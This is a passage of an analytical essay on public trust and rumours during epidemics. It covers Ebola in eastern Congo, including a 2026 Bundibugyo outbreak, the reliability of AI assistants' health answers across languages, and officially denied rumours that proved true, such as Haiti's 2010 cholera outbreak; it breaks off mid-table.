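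These associations were measured at one point in time. Distrust may have led people to refuse the vaccine, or a bad experience with the response may have caused both the distrust and the refusal. Harvard Gazette's *Inoculating against misinformation* (2019) describes a later survey round, which found that by December 2018, 82% of people in Beni would accept vaccination, compared with 38% in Butembo. It also reports that new cases had fallen to almost none in Beni, while infection rates were high in Butembo. Pham credited hard work by responders and growing cooperation from residents. With only two cities to compare, it is hard to tell whether trust brought cases down or success against the disease increased trust.

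Other surveys found different levels of trust. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area* reports that 83% of people across North Kivu, the province that contains both cities, trusted health workers and 85% would take the vaccine. In November 2018, 12% of the 670 people surveyed for *Social resistance drives persistent transmission of Ebola virus disease* denied that Ebola existed, while 72% agreed with at least one statement of dissatisfaction or mistrust. Most respondents were students, so the percentages do not describe the region, but they show that someone can accept that a disease exists and still distrust the people fighting it.

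*On the coloniality of global public health* objects that the Vinck survey's findings helped journalists and officials blame the spread of Ebola on the false beliefs of those who suffered from it. The survey does not support that explanation. Its respondents had reasons for distrust that correcting their beliefs about the virus would not have removed, and far more of them had heard about Ebola from friends and family (89%) than from the national government (29%).

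### What a high trust score can hide

In the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2026, trust has become "as critical as public health capacity", according to *Putting Communities and Trust at the Centre of Outbreak Control* (Ramalingam, Moran and colleagues, 2026). Aid organisations have therefore begun to measure it. After an outbreak in Kasai province, in central Congo, with 53 confirmed cases between August and October 2025, the Red Cross surveyed residents about its response. Volunteers asked about the organisation's competence and values, collected 1,513 complete responses between 27 February and 13 March 2026, and converted them to scores out of 10.

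The Red Cross scored 9.21 for competence and 8.97 for values. Its lowest score, by a wide margin, was 7.67 for transparency. The high scores should be treated with caution because Red Cross volunteers were asking people to rate the Red Cross, and many respondents had volunteered for it or received its help. The text gives the share who had volunteered as 37%, but a table gives 951 people, or about 63%. The note on weighting also cites a census of Nepal, presumably left over from another survey.

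The lower transparency score is more informative, since the same politeness should have raised all the scores. People seem to have thought well of the Red Cross's help but less well of how openly it made decisions. Even with better sampling, though, such a survey would measure whether people trust an organisation, not whether its actions deserve that trust.

### Who trusts AI with health questions

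The newest polls on trust in AI assistants come from the United States. In a KFF poll from February and March 2026, 69% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information. Among adults who had not used it for this, 18% trusted it that much. Experience may build trust, or people who distrust AI may never ask it about their health.

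Even among users, many evidently find an answer useful without being sure that it is right. In the same poll, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about physical health, but only 19% were very satisfied. In an October 2025 Pew survey reported by Healthcare Dive, 18% of users rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half called chatbots very convenient. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% found it somewhat helpful (Pew Research Center).

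Adults are also less confident that they can spot false health information from AI than from other sources. In May 2026, 56% told KFF they could tell true from false health information when it came from AI, compared with 61% for social media, 77% for family and friends and 80% for doctors. The figure for AI was 69% among those who used it for health at least monthly and 51% among everyone else. Younger adults, graduates and people with incomes of $90,000 or more were more confident than others. These figures don't measure whether people can actually tell the difference.

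People with poor access to care may depend on AI most. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among those without regular access. In KFF's March poll, 38% of users under 30 gave lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason for using AI, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited the cost of seeing a provider. People without a trusted provider also hold more false beliefs: 39% thought it definitely or probably true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism, compared with 24% of those who had one (KFF (2026)). For these people, an AI assistant may be the only available source informed by the medical evidence.

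### Could an AI assistant be a trusted messenger?

An assistant has some advantages over a canvasser. It is available at five in the morning, when few clinics are open, and can go through the same worry twenty times without impatience. In the March poll, 36% of users said that feeling more comfortable looking things up privately was a major reason for asking AI about health. Privacy can matter a great deal in an epidemic. Canvassers in Monrovia reported suspected cases to the government, including those they learned about from relatives. Someone whose relative has a fever might first tell an assistant that does not shame or report anyone.

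The same privacy would leave health workers unaware of a possible case. About 77% of adults are concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, although 41% of those who use AI for health have uploaded such information.

Whether people should trust an assistant is a separate question from whether they do. In 2014, Liberia's health ministry correctly said that Ebola was real, but many people did not believe it. A well-liked canvasser could also have persuaded a whole block of something false. Four conditions help to separate the two questions: whether the listener knows the messenger, and whether the messenger is competent, well-meaning and answerable for mistakes.

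Most Monrovia residents came to know their canvassers over weeks of visits. People can similarly get to know an AI assistant by using it every day, and they may come to trust it through answers they can check, such as a recipe that works. But a good recipe is weak evidence that the assistant is right about vaccine safety. Neighbours could see how a canvasser lived off duty, while users see only their own conversations with the assistant. The company may also replace the model without users noticing any change in its name or tone.

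A current assistant is far more medically competent than a volunteer with two days' training, but the volunteers had a narrower job. They had to know a few symptoms, a few rules and where to send the sick, and they could look at the person who was asking. An assistant takes on nearly any question, and its weak answers look much like its strong ones. Volunteers who did not know something could also ask the head of the response, as one in West Point did.

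Good intentions are harder to establish. Canvassers showed that they were not profiting, but an AI company cannot do the same because it is a business. It may still want its health answers to be accurate, since bad ones could drive customers away. But it also gains when people enjoy the conversation and come back, whether or not the answers were right. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 59% did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly. An assistant's politeness is no evidence either way, because the company trains it to be polite whatever the company's motives.

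An assistant does worst on accountability. A resident of West Point who had received bad advice could walk to the canvasser's house. A ChatGPT user can stop using the program, complain or go to court, but must first find out that the answer was wrong. Of those who used AI for physical health advice, 42% did not follow up with a doctor, who might have caught a mistake. The company also risks much less on any single answer than a canvasser did. Trials of chatbots that discuss vaccines with people can show whether an assistant persuades without this accountability, but a persuasive assistant can still be wrong.

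Tsai and colleagues suggest that formal institutions, such as libel laws, or technological platforms could in theory play the role that neighbours played in Monrovia. A company whose AI assistant answers health questions could publish its known errors, tell affected users and let an outside body investigate complaints and impose penalties. That body would itself need to be credible, and 67% of adults in the survey reported by The Next Web did not trust the government to regulate AI.

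A clinic could put a local nurse's name and phone number beside the assistant's answers. Patients would have someone to hold responsible, and the nurse could correct answers that ignored local conditions. But the nurse would be vouching for a system they did not build and could not inspect. The canvassers took a similar risk for the Ministry of Health, and people threw stones at some of them for it.

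## Ebola in eastern Congo, 2026

Congolese authorities declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026 in Ituri, a mining province in the north-east where armed groups have attacked civilians for years. The outbreak was the country's 17th since 1976. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no licensed vaccine or treatment, and it had already spread unnoticed for weeks. On 17 May the WHO declared an international public health emergency.

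By 2 December the country had 12,550 confirmed cases in eight provinces and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In less than seven months, the outbreak had killed more than half as many people as the West African epidemic. The table compares the December count with those from early June, in Kabumba and Adetayo's *As Ebola spreads in Congo* (2026), and from the July and August bulletins of the WHO and its emergency team.

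| Date (2026) | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Deaths as a share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 363 | 62 | 17% |
| 15 July | 2,124 | 828 | 39% |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 48% |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 49% |

The last column rose at least partly because many patients in the June count had only just tested positive and had not yet died or recovered. Anyone who read the June figure as the risk of dying would have badly underestimated that risk. Even in December, about 2,800 patients had no recorded outcome.

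### Rumours and attacks

Kabumba and Adetayo reported from Bunia, Ituri's capital, that many residents dismissed news of the outbreak as a "Western conspiracy". Others blamed witchcraft or a curse. A resident of the town of Lita told ActionAid (*1 in 3 people in Ituri believe Ebola is not real*) that some neighbours called the disease satanic, some thought people had invented it to make money, and some believed strong alcohol made them immune. Similar beliefs about alcohol accompanied the methanol deaths in Iran in 2020.

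People also feared the hospitals. Richard Lokudi, medical director of the hospital in Mongbwalu, the mining town where the outbreak was first identified, said people expected health workers to inject them with the disease (Kahondwa, 2026, *In the DRC fighting Ebola means fighting rumours*). They also believed that patients who entered a treatment centre never came back. Lokudi called this completely false. The injection rumour is false, but about half of all confirmed patients have died, so many families know someone who never came back. They would have more reason to believe an answer that admitted the deaths, denied the injection rumour and explained that early care improves the chances of survival.

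The fear had practical consequences. Families hid sick relatives. In Bunia, contact tracers, who look for people a patient may have infected, had to leave when neighbours threatened them. People threw stones at burial teams and drove them away from bodies that were still highly infectious. In May, an angry crowd in Mongbwalu burned down a treatment tent.

Insecurity Insight's *What Evidence That These Statistics Are Not Lies?* (2026), a briefing on social media and attacks, lists six incidents between 15 and 20 June:

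- In Butembo, armed men took a woman and her six-year-old daughter, who had tested positive for Ebola, from a hospital. The two later turned up at a treatment centre 18 kilometres away.
- In Ituri, armed groups briefly kidnapped five response workers.
- Near Beni, unidentified people wrecked a health centre soon after an Ebola patient had left for a specialised facility.
- In Bunia, residents destroyed a treatment centre at the Evangelical Medical Centre.
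- In Beni, residents stoned and beat two health workers who had come to disinfect a dead patient's home. It was unclear whether one of them survived.
- Also in Beni, residents tried to set fire to an isolation building.

Rumours did not necessarily cause all six. Residents reportedly accused the two workers in Beni of fabricating the disease for gain, but armed groups kidnap people in Ituri for many reasons. It is also hard to say how many patients went missing because of rumours. In August, health authorities said 60% to 70% of new cases were not among the contacts they were monitoring, according to WZID's *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*. Some of those people may have been hiding, but others lived where tracers could not safely go, and some health workers were on strike over pay. At the end of November, officials still blamed both attacks and misinformation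 for making the outbreak harder to stop, according to AP's *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026).

### "Ebola business"

The most persistent rumour was that Ebola is a business, meaning that officials, aid organisations or health workers invented the disease, or keep the outbreak going, to collect money. In WHO Africa's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 16–31 May 2026* (2026), the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance, a network that the WHO hosts, described the idea as highly visible in Congo within two weeks of the declaration. The rumour also appeared in Kenya and Nigeria.

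People in the region were already using the phrase during the outbreak of 2018–2020. According to *Rapid Synthesis of Social and Behavioural Science learnings on Ebola* (2026), a briefing for people working on the new outbreak, residents saw a billion-dollar response bring inflated rents, kickbacks for jobs, and payments to security contractors and politicians. They also saw the authorities postpone elections in the affected areas, which were opposition strongholds, so the virus looked to them like a political invention.

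People had new grievances in 2026. Commenters on social media complained that front-line health workers had gone five or six months without pay. On 19 June, the government's spokesman, Patrick Muyaya, posted a reply to an aid organisation that had warned of dangerous gaps in the response. People responding to his post criticised the government, and one asked Muyaya how much he had embezzled so far.

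"Ebola business" therefore covers several claims that need different answers. Nobody invented the virus, which laboratories have found in thousands of patients. People did profit from the response in 2018–2020. Auditors would have to determine whether anyone is stealing from the current response, because an AI assistant cannot settle that by consulting health guidance. If the assistant labels the whole idea misinformation, it will be wrong about the earlier profits, which the user may know about from experience.

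For its *DRC Ebola Knowledge, Attitudes and Practices Survey* (2026), GeoPoll asked people whether five statements were true or false. It marks four as false, including the claims that foreigners created Ebola in a laboratory and that salt water or herbs prevent it. It sensibly gives no correct answer for the fifth, that Ebola "is used to make money for foreigners or organisations".

### Why the measurements differ

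Estimates of how many people believed such things ranged from a few per cent to about a third, mainly because the organisations counted different things.

| Source | What it counted | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActionAid | Residents' answers; no sample size given | Three health zones in Ituri | 64% thought Ebola real and without a spiritual or mystical cause |
| GeoPoll | Answers from 1,497 people, in French | All 26 provinces, August | 28% thought foreigners created Ebola in a laboratory |
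| Insecurity Insight | Public comments on Facebook and X | Accounts in Congo, June | 2% to 5% a week contained a harmful narrative |
| WHO Africa | Themes in conversations | Several African countries, late May | "Ebola business" highly visible; no percentages |

ActionAid's headline claims that one in three people in Ituri believe Ebola is not real, but its figure does not show that. The other 36% include anyone who thinks Ebola is real but has a mystical cause, and perhaps people who were unsure. Someone who believes a curse brought the virus may still accept care in a treatment centre. The Standard's *'No Ebola here'* then repeated the figure as "nearly one in three" who did not believe Ebola was real. An AI assistant that searches the web could easily find the headline and miss the more careful sentence beneath it.

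GeoPoll's survey asked about a narrower belief than ActionAid's and covered the whole country, most of which had no cases. Respondents also had to know French, which excluded many people in the villages around Mongbwalu. Comparing the two results therefore cannot show whether disbelief fell between the surveys.

Insecurity Insight counted comments, but most people who hold a belief never comment about it. Analysts read all the comments but had no time to code each one, so the percentages come from a search for keywords linked to denial, "Ebola business", bioweapons, hate speech and conspiracies about aid. The search misses sarcasm and hints, so the percentages are approximate minimums. Of the 1,547 posts in the week of 15–22 June, 885 came from Kinshasa, the capital, which is on the other side of the country from the outbreak.

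The total number of comments can also distort the percentage. The harmful share fell from about 5% to 2% that week, which Insecurity Insight attributes to a flood of political comments. One statement by an opposition politician about football and bad government drew 1,160 of the 4,382 comments. But the number of comments counted as harmful also fell, from about 164 (5% of the previous week's 3,282) to about 88 (2% of 4,382). Had it stayed at 164, the share would still have been nearly 4%. So either people posted fewer harmful comments or the keywords missed more of them.

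All six listed attacks happened in the same week, when the harmful share was the lowest of the six periods Insecurity Insight had measured. An official who used that share to predict violence would have been least concerned during the week of the attacks.

Field researchers heard rumours that were less visible online. The aid organisation Mercy Corps recorded rumours in four places in Ituri that blamed the Hema or Nande, two ethnic groups, for bringing Ebola. The province has a history of ethnic violence, so a rumour like this can be dangerous even if few people repeat it.

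The briefing also compared the comments with 508 clips from six radio stations. Broadcasters focused on countering denial, witchcraft stories and the claim that organisations had invented the disease for money. The online audience was mostly angry about corruption and unpaid staff, which the broadcasts rarely mentioned. In Liberia, too, the rumour that people were profiting from Ebola was common in text messages and rare on the radio.

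### Ignorance or justified distrust

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, has warned that misinformation is almost as dangerous as the virus. If people resist because they lack accurate information, the remedy is to provide it, and many people did lack it. Only 34% of ActionAid's respondents could name three ways Ebola spreads. About 80% of GeoPoll's respondents did not know that a survivor can still pass on the virus through some body fluids.

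Responders created one of the gaps themselves. They told the public that this species had no treatment and then announced that patients had recovered. Commenters asked what medicine those patients had received, and one asked why anyone would "exterminate the population" when a solution existed. There was no approved drug against the virus, but nurses can replace lost fluids and treat complications while the patient's immune system fights the infection. Responders should have explained this from the beginning, and an AI assistant could explain it well.

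Sriram Shamasunder argues the opposite in a New Humanitarian essay republished by allAfrica (2026), calling the outbreak a crisis of history, not misinformation. After the crowd burned the tent in Mongbwalu, international responders planned to do more to educate people and correct false claims, which Shamasunder thinks mistook the problem. Residents had watched outsiders take the region's minerals and do little about massacres or malaria, then arrive in force for Ebola. Some responders had also sexually abused women during the 2018–2020 outbreak. A person with that experience can reasonably doubt the next team's motives.

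Mercy Corps' *DRC Ebola Outbreak* partly supports this view. Its researchers held 70 interviews in seven camps and other sites for displaced people in Ituri. The residents understood that Ebola was real and dangerous. But many lacked water, soap, aid or care they trusted, so more facts about the virus would not have helped them much.

The two explanations imply different ways of persuading people to cooperate. Shamasunder and colleagues worked on the response in Guinea in 2014, where they recruited opposition politicians, sent anthropologists to listen to residents and changed the burial rules with their help. They recall in their essay that people who may still have doubted that Ebola was real then went along with the measures. If so, responders can sometimes get people to cooperate before convincing them that the disease is real. However, this account comes from people who helped run the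 programme, and they had no comparison group.

A case from Bunia fits both explanations. A family would not let health workers take samples from a relative who had died, and refused a safe burial. They agreed to both after Ignace Bingi, a local pastor, talked with them several times. Perhaps Bingi explained something that the health team had not, or perhaps the family just needed to hear the same things from someone they knew.

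It seems best to decide how to respond to each rumour separately. People who ask how a patient can recover without a cure need information, while those who ask where the money went need the accounts published and the nurses paid. Opening a coffin is just as dangerous when people have good reasons for distrust, so health workers still have to correct dangerous claims while they deal with the grievances.

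### "Is there an Ebola vaccine?"

Whether there is a vaccine for Ebola depends on the species. Licensed vaccines work against the Zaire species, which caused the West African epidemic, the 2018–2020 outbreak and the 2025 outbreak in Kasai. None was licensed for the Bundibugyo species when it caused the 2026 outbreak in Ituri. A simple yes would therefore have been right in Kasai but misleading in Ituri less than a year later.

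An AI model that relies on its training alone is likely to make this mistake, because almost everything written about Ebola vaccines before May 2026 concerned Zaire. This type of error is also common. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 wrong answers that models gave to questions about other vaccines. In 49% of them, the model made a general statement that left out the limits of the particular vaccine.

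A simple "yes" could do harm in several ways. Someone who received the Zaire vaccine in 2019 might think they were protected and wash a relative's body. Someone else might put off precautions until the vaccine arrived. A third might ask at the clinic, hear that there was none and conclude that health workers were withholding it. The commenter who wrote about extermination already believed something similar.

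A plain "no" is better, but it is wrong for a user in an area with a Zaire outbreak, and it will become wrong in Ituri if regulators approve a vaccine. A safe answer has to name the virus species and the place. If the assistant does not know where the user is, it can ask or explain which outbreak each part of the answer applies to.

An assistant's answer about Ebola vaccines also has to give a date. In June, scientists were developing four vaccines, two of which might be ready for trials within two months, according to *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026). UN News reported in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) that there was still no approved vaccine or treatment on 21 July. An assistant answering in December should look for a newer report.

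An AI assistant that searches the web can still misinform people. Semafor's *WHO plans Ebola vaccine trials*, published on 25 June 2026, described trials of two experimental drugs under that headline. An assistant that relied on the headline would have told people that vaccine trials were coming and cited a respectable source.

Finally, an assistant's answer should include something the person can do where they are. The social scientists' briefing warns that telling people to wash their hands where there is no clean water only frustrates them. Local conditions can also change overnight. Residents destroyed the treatment centre in Bunia on 18 June, and an assistant that still recommended it after that would have sent sick people to a centre that could no longer treat them.

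For someone in Bunia in late July, a safe answer might have read:

> The licensed Ebola vaccines protect against the Zaire species. The outbreak in Ituri is caused by a different species, Bundibugyo, which had no approved vaccine on 21 July 2026. If you had an Ebola vaccine in an earlier outbreak, you can't rely on it now. You should avoid contact with the body fluids of anyone who is ill, and you should not touch the body of anyone who may have died of Ebola. If someone at home has a fever or is vomiting, you should keep others away from them and call your health centre or the local Ebola team. I can't confirm which centres are open today, so it's best to ask before you travel.

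This answer is longer than "yes", and some users will not read to the end, so the fact about Bundibugyo has to come early. Without the last sentence, an assistant may give a clinic name or phone number that is out of date or does not exist.

### Answers in French, Swahili and Lingala

Many people in eastern Congo would ask the question in Swahili, Lingala or a smaller local language. According to the social scientists' briefing, "vaccine" and "disinfect" do not translate easily into local languages, and "suspected case" can suggest that the patient has committed a crime. An assistant's answer can therefore be medically correct but still confusing or insulting.

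In npj Vaccines, Chen and colleagues report the largest recent test of vaccine knowledge in several languages, which put 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines to 13 models. The models averaged 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese, but the questions differed between languages, so the Chinese set may have been harder. When the researchers gave two of the models 100 matched questions, each model's results differed between languages on at most 7% of them, and the differences between English and Chinese could have been due to chance.

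The benchmark has no questions in French or any African language and none about Ebola vaccines, and the newest models tested date from early 2025. The models did best on misconceptions, answering 93% of those questions correctly, compared with about 83% of questions about vaccine doses and types. So they may be better at rejecting a familiar myth than at explaining which vaccine works against which species of Ebola virus.

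Strong models seem to work nearly as well in French as in English. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) compared diagnoses in the two languages. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, got full marks for the final diagnosis in about 86% of cases in both. Llama-405B, an older model that anyone can download, did so in 68% of cases in English and 63% in French.

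The gap between models is much wider in some African languages. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested medical answers in Hausa, a major language of West Africa. The study's one leading commercial model scored 2.00 for correctness in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and raters judged none of its answers harmful. For small models that can run on a local computer, the share of harmful answers rose from 5% in English to 38% in Hausa. One of these small models often replied to Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated East African language.

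This is a problem for eastern Congo, where the WHO lists poor mobile networks among the obstacles to the response. A small model that works offline would suit a rural clinic, but if the Hausa results hold for local languages, it would also be the most dangerous kind to use. It also could not look up information about the latest outbreak.

Results are more encouraging in Kinyarwanda, which people speak in Rwanda and parts of eastern Congo. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), the two best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, scored about 4.5 out of 5 overall. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still scored above local clinicians. The comparison covers only the quality of answers to health questions, and clinicians can also examine patients.

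When an assistant searches for information, the search may also work less well in Swahili. *AfrIFact* (2026) measured how well programs found relevant health documents, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right documents appear near the top of the first ten results. A widely used program scored 0.52 in English and 0.37 in Swahili. One adapted to African languages scored 0.59 and 0.53, so developers can close much of the gap.

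Lingala is missing from AfrIFact and from *CLINIC* (2025), a medical benchmark in 15 languages that include French and Swahili. There appears to be no published test of AI health answers in Lingala. Even a good result in standard Swahili would not show that an assistant can answer health questions well in Congo. One comment quoted by Insecurity Insight, which defends the people of Beni, is in Congolese Swahili with informal spelling and French words such as "pays" mixed in. People may well write to an assistant this way, and a benchmark of carefully edited sentences does not test that.

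### AI in the response

Officials and researchers have used AI a good deal in this outbreak. The WHO and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have used it to speed up the medical response, according to Euronews' *La IA optimiza la respuesta contra el ébola en la RDC* (2026). The English version, *AI in healthcare* (2026), gives the example of a situation report that took an hour instead of a day. Akwagyiram describes tools that compare the location of cases with areas of conflict, and a WHO platform with a chatbot that lets health officials ask about its data in plain language. GeoPoll uses Claude to write the analysis of its survey and warns that someone should review the text before using it elsewhere.

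According to WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* (2026), the WHO's AI-enabled warning system put the probability of spread to Uganda at 80% on the day of the declaration, and laboratory tests there then confirmed two cases. Apolitical's *LOVS* describes a mapping tool whose developers used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to help write the code. On 20 April, the tool's prototype predicted that Ebola or a related virus would newly infect someone in sub-Saharan Africa within six months. Both forecasts came true, but one success each is little evidence of accuracy, and outbreaks of these viruses are frequent enough that the April prediction was not very bold.

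All of these tools serve people who can check the output against other data. No published study seems to have tested what AI assistants told the public about this outbreak, or counted how many people in Ituri and North Kivu asked them. Researchers could run an inexpensive first test by asking the main assistants the vaccine question every week in French, Congolese Swahili and Lingala, and having a health worker in Bunia mark the answers.

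## Cholera in Haiti, 2010, and other rumours that were true

In October 2010, Haitians said that United Nations peacekeepers had brought cholera into the country. UN officials denied it, but the Haitians were right. An AI assistant that repeated official denials would have misled people then, although it would be correct to repeat the WHO's denial that anyone invented Ebola.

### The rumour and the denials

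Nobody had confirmed a case of cholera in Haiti before October 2010. After laboratories identified the disease on 21 October, several explanations circulated. Katz (2010) reports in *UN worries its troops caused cholera in Haiti* that some people blamed a black powder dropped into a river by helicopter, and others a poison poured into a dam in the Dominican Republic. Near the town of Mirebalais, farmers said they had seen waste from a UN base flowing into a stream. The stream feeds the Artibonite, Haiti's longest river, and within days hundreds of people downstream had died.

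The base housed 454 soldiers from Nepal, who had arrived in three groups between 9 and 16 October. On 26 October the UN mission issued a denial, quoted in Trend's *MINUSTAH denies rumour that it spread cholera in Haiti* (2010). It said the septic tanks met American environmental standards, a contractor emptied them every week, and the disposal site was 250 metres from the river. Journalists who visited the next day found a tank overflowing and foul, dark liquid running from a broken pipe towards the river. The UN said this was kitchen and shower waste. The contractor said it had emptied the tanks on 11 October and had not returned until after the outbreak began.

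The UN also pointed out that none of the soldiers had shown signs of cholera. But about 75% of infected people never do, and nobody had tested the soldiers. Water samples from the base had tested negative at a laboratory that normally tested patients and had worked for the UN mission since 2004. It reported the results on patient forms, which listed a 40-year-old man with a misspelt version of the mission's name. Arthur Reingold, an epidemiologist at Berkeley, said that a negative test of this kind proves nothing.

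Other institutions did not press the matter. The WHO said that finding the source was not a priority. An official of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said the agency was being cautious about Nepal because the issue was politically sensitive for its partners in Haiti. As late as 10 November, the UN mission's spokesman told Haitian reporters that the concerns were not well-founded. Riots against the UN broke out the following week. After the riots and inquiries from health experts, Edmond Mulet, the head of the mission, agreed that a thorough investigation was necessary. He said the rumour had at first seemed minor, like those the mission dealt with every day.

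### Tracing the source

French and Haitian epidemiologists spent three weeks in November visiting the affected areas and collecting daily case counts. In *Understanding the Cholera Epidemic, Haiti* (Piarroux, Barrais et al., 2011), they traced the first hospital patients to a family in Meille, the village beside the base, where the epidemic began on 14 October. Villagers drank from the stream below the base, and Haitian investigators had seen a pipe discharging the base's sewage into it.

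Cases then rose suddenly downstream. By noon on 21 October, less than 48 hours after the first alert from the lower Artibonite, health workers there had reported 3,020 cases and 129 deaths. In the rest of Haiti, the daily number of cases took 19 days to pass 1,000, so ordinary spread from person to person could hardly explain the jump. In the researchers' statistical model, communes (local districts) downstream of Meille had nearly five times the risk of others, while distance from Mirebalais made no measurable difference. If travellers had carried cholera along the roads, communes nearer Mirebalais should have had a higher risk.

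Piarroux and colleagues also estimated how many bacteria it would take to contaminate the Artibonite. They assumed a concentration of 10⁵ bacteria per litre, lasting three hours, in a river carrying 100 cubic metres (10⁵ litres) a second:

10⁵ per litre × 10⁵ litres per second × 10,800 seconds ≈ 10¹⁴ bacteria

One cubic metre of cholera patients' watery stools can contain that many, so a single load of sewage could have been enough. In *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2016), Philip Alston, the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, reports that a contractor's driver found the disposal pit full on 16 or 17 October and dumped the waste, much of which entered the stream. The first villagers were already ill by then, so the leaking pipe presumably infected them, and the dumping may explain what happened downstream. Piarroux and colleagues warned that epidemiology alone cannot identify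 the exact event.

Some scientists thought instead that harmless cholera bacteria already living in Haiti's coastal waters had become dangerous under unusual environmental conditions. *The 2010 Cholera Outbreak in Haiti* (Orata, Keim and Boucher, 2014) describes the genetic studies that counted heavily against this. In November 2010 the CDC found that samples from different patients were indistinguishable, which suggested that the bacteria had arrived once, from one source. In August 2011 the first study to include samples from Nepal found that three Haitian and three Nepalese samples differed by only one or two letters in the part of the genome that all the samples shared. In 2013 CDC scientists used the rate at which mutations accumulate to estimate that the Haitian strains last had a common ancestor between 23 July and 17 October 2010, which fits an arrival with the soldiers.

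### What the UN acknowledged

Ban Ki-moon, then UN secretary-general, appointed four outside experts in January 2011 to find the source. In May they reported that human activity had contaminated the stream with a South Asian strain. They added that the epidemic also required poor sanitation and weak health care, and concluded that it was "not the fault of, or deliberate action of, a group or individual". Haiti's poor sanitation helps explain why so many people died, but not who brought the bacteria. In 2013 the same experts wrote that people associated with the base were the most likely source.

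The UN went on disputing its responsibility for years. Alston shows how its documents avoided the subject by writing that cholera "emerged" or "occurred", or by dismissing questions about responsibility as a "blame game". UN News' *UN's Ban apologizes to people of Haiti* (2016) reports that Ban apologised on 1 December 2016, telling the General Assembly that "we are profoundly sorry for our role". Ban accepted a moral responsibility to the victims and promised them material support. But DW's *UN 'sorry' for role in Haiti cholera outbreak* (2016) notes that Ban did not say the UN had started the outbreak, and Alston had complained that August that the UN still denied legal responsibility. The United Nations' *A new approach to cholera in Haiti* (2016) reports 794,630 suspected cases and 9,307 deaths by October 2016.

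### Spies, abuse and a virus in the air

In Pakistan, the Taliban had long accused health workers of spying for the United States and claimed that polio vaccination was meant to sterilise Muslim girls. Before July 2011, most health officials would have called both claims false. That month The Guardian revealed that the CIA had run a sham vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, hoping to obtain DNA from children in Osama bin Laden's compound. The spying claim was now partly true, though the sterilisation claim was still false.

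Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured what happened to immunisation. They compared children born before and after the news, in districts with more or less support for Islamist parties:

effect = (after − before, high support) − (after − before, low support)

The subtraction removes changes that affected the whole country equally. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with very high Islamist support (the 90th percentile) relative to those with very low support (the 10th). In a summary for the Cato Institute, the two economists report that the districts had followed similar trends before the news and that the supply of vaccination drives did not diverge afterwards. The decline was larger for girls, as one would expect if parents believed the sterilisation story. The method cannot separate the effect of the news from that of the Taliban's use of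 it, and the economists attribute the decline to the two combined.

During the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, residents who complained of an "Ebola business" spoke of kickbacks for jobs, and many women said the kickback was sex. Flummerfelt and Peyton gathered accounts from 51 women in Beni in *Terrified, disgusted, ashamed*, and at least 30 of the women described men who said they worked for the WHO. Most of the 24 organisations that gave the reporters figures had received no complaints. Yet half a dozen senior UN officials and aid workers called the practice an open secret, according to *How aid workers got away with sex abuse in Congo's Ebola crisis*, by the same reporters.

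The reporting led the WHO to set up the Independent Commission (2021), whose investigators held 210 interviews, 75 of them with alleged victims. The New Daily (2021) reported that the commission counted 83 alleged perpetrators, 21 of them employed by the WHO, and nine allegations of rape. Tedros, the WHO's head, had visited the country 14 times during the outbreak. According to Health Policy Watch, he said that nobody had raised the issue with him and he probably should have asked. The lack of complaints had been poor evidence that nothing was wrong, because most of the women interviewed did not know how to report abuse and many feared losing their jobs if they did.

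The third denial concerned a scientific question, whether COVID-19 spread through the air. On 28 March 2020, as people on social media claimed it did, the WHO posted on Twitter, under the word "FACT", that the disease was not airborne. Infection specialists traditionally kept the word "airborne" for diseases such as measles, in which tiny particles stay infectious over long distances. They thought the new virus travelled mainly in larger droplets that soon fell to the ground. Most readers did not know this distinction and could easily conclude that they were safe a metre or two from an infected person. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter urging health authorities to recognise airborne transmission. The WHO accepted in 2021 that people could catch the virus by inhaling small particles, including across a poorly ventilated room. In March 2020 it could have said that nobody yet knew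 how much airborne spread mattered and advised people to open windows anyway.

### Three rules for an AI assistant

When a user asks about a claim that officials deny, an assistant could repeat the official position, weigh the evidence, or report that people disagree. We can test each approach on two rumours from the same weeks in Haiti, one true and one false.

The false rumour was that people were spreading cholera with a magic powder. Most of the rural Haitians interviewed for *‘It was a ravage!’* remembered their communities blaming the first deaths on witchcraft or the powder. In November the rumour reached the remote south-west, where mobs with machetes killed a dozen people accused of making the powder (Associated Press (2010)). By 23 December the head of Haiti's Vodou religion was saying that at least 45 priests had been killed, according to Reuters (2010).

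| Rule | "UN soldiers brought cholera" (late October 2010) | "People are spreading cholera with a powder" |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the official position | No. The base's septic tanks meet the required standards. | No. Cholera comes from bacteria in water and food. |
| Weigh the evidence | Quite possibly. The soldiers came from a country with cholera and the cases are downstream of their base, but nobody has tested them. | No. Cholera is a known disease, and the cases follow the river. |
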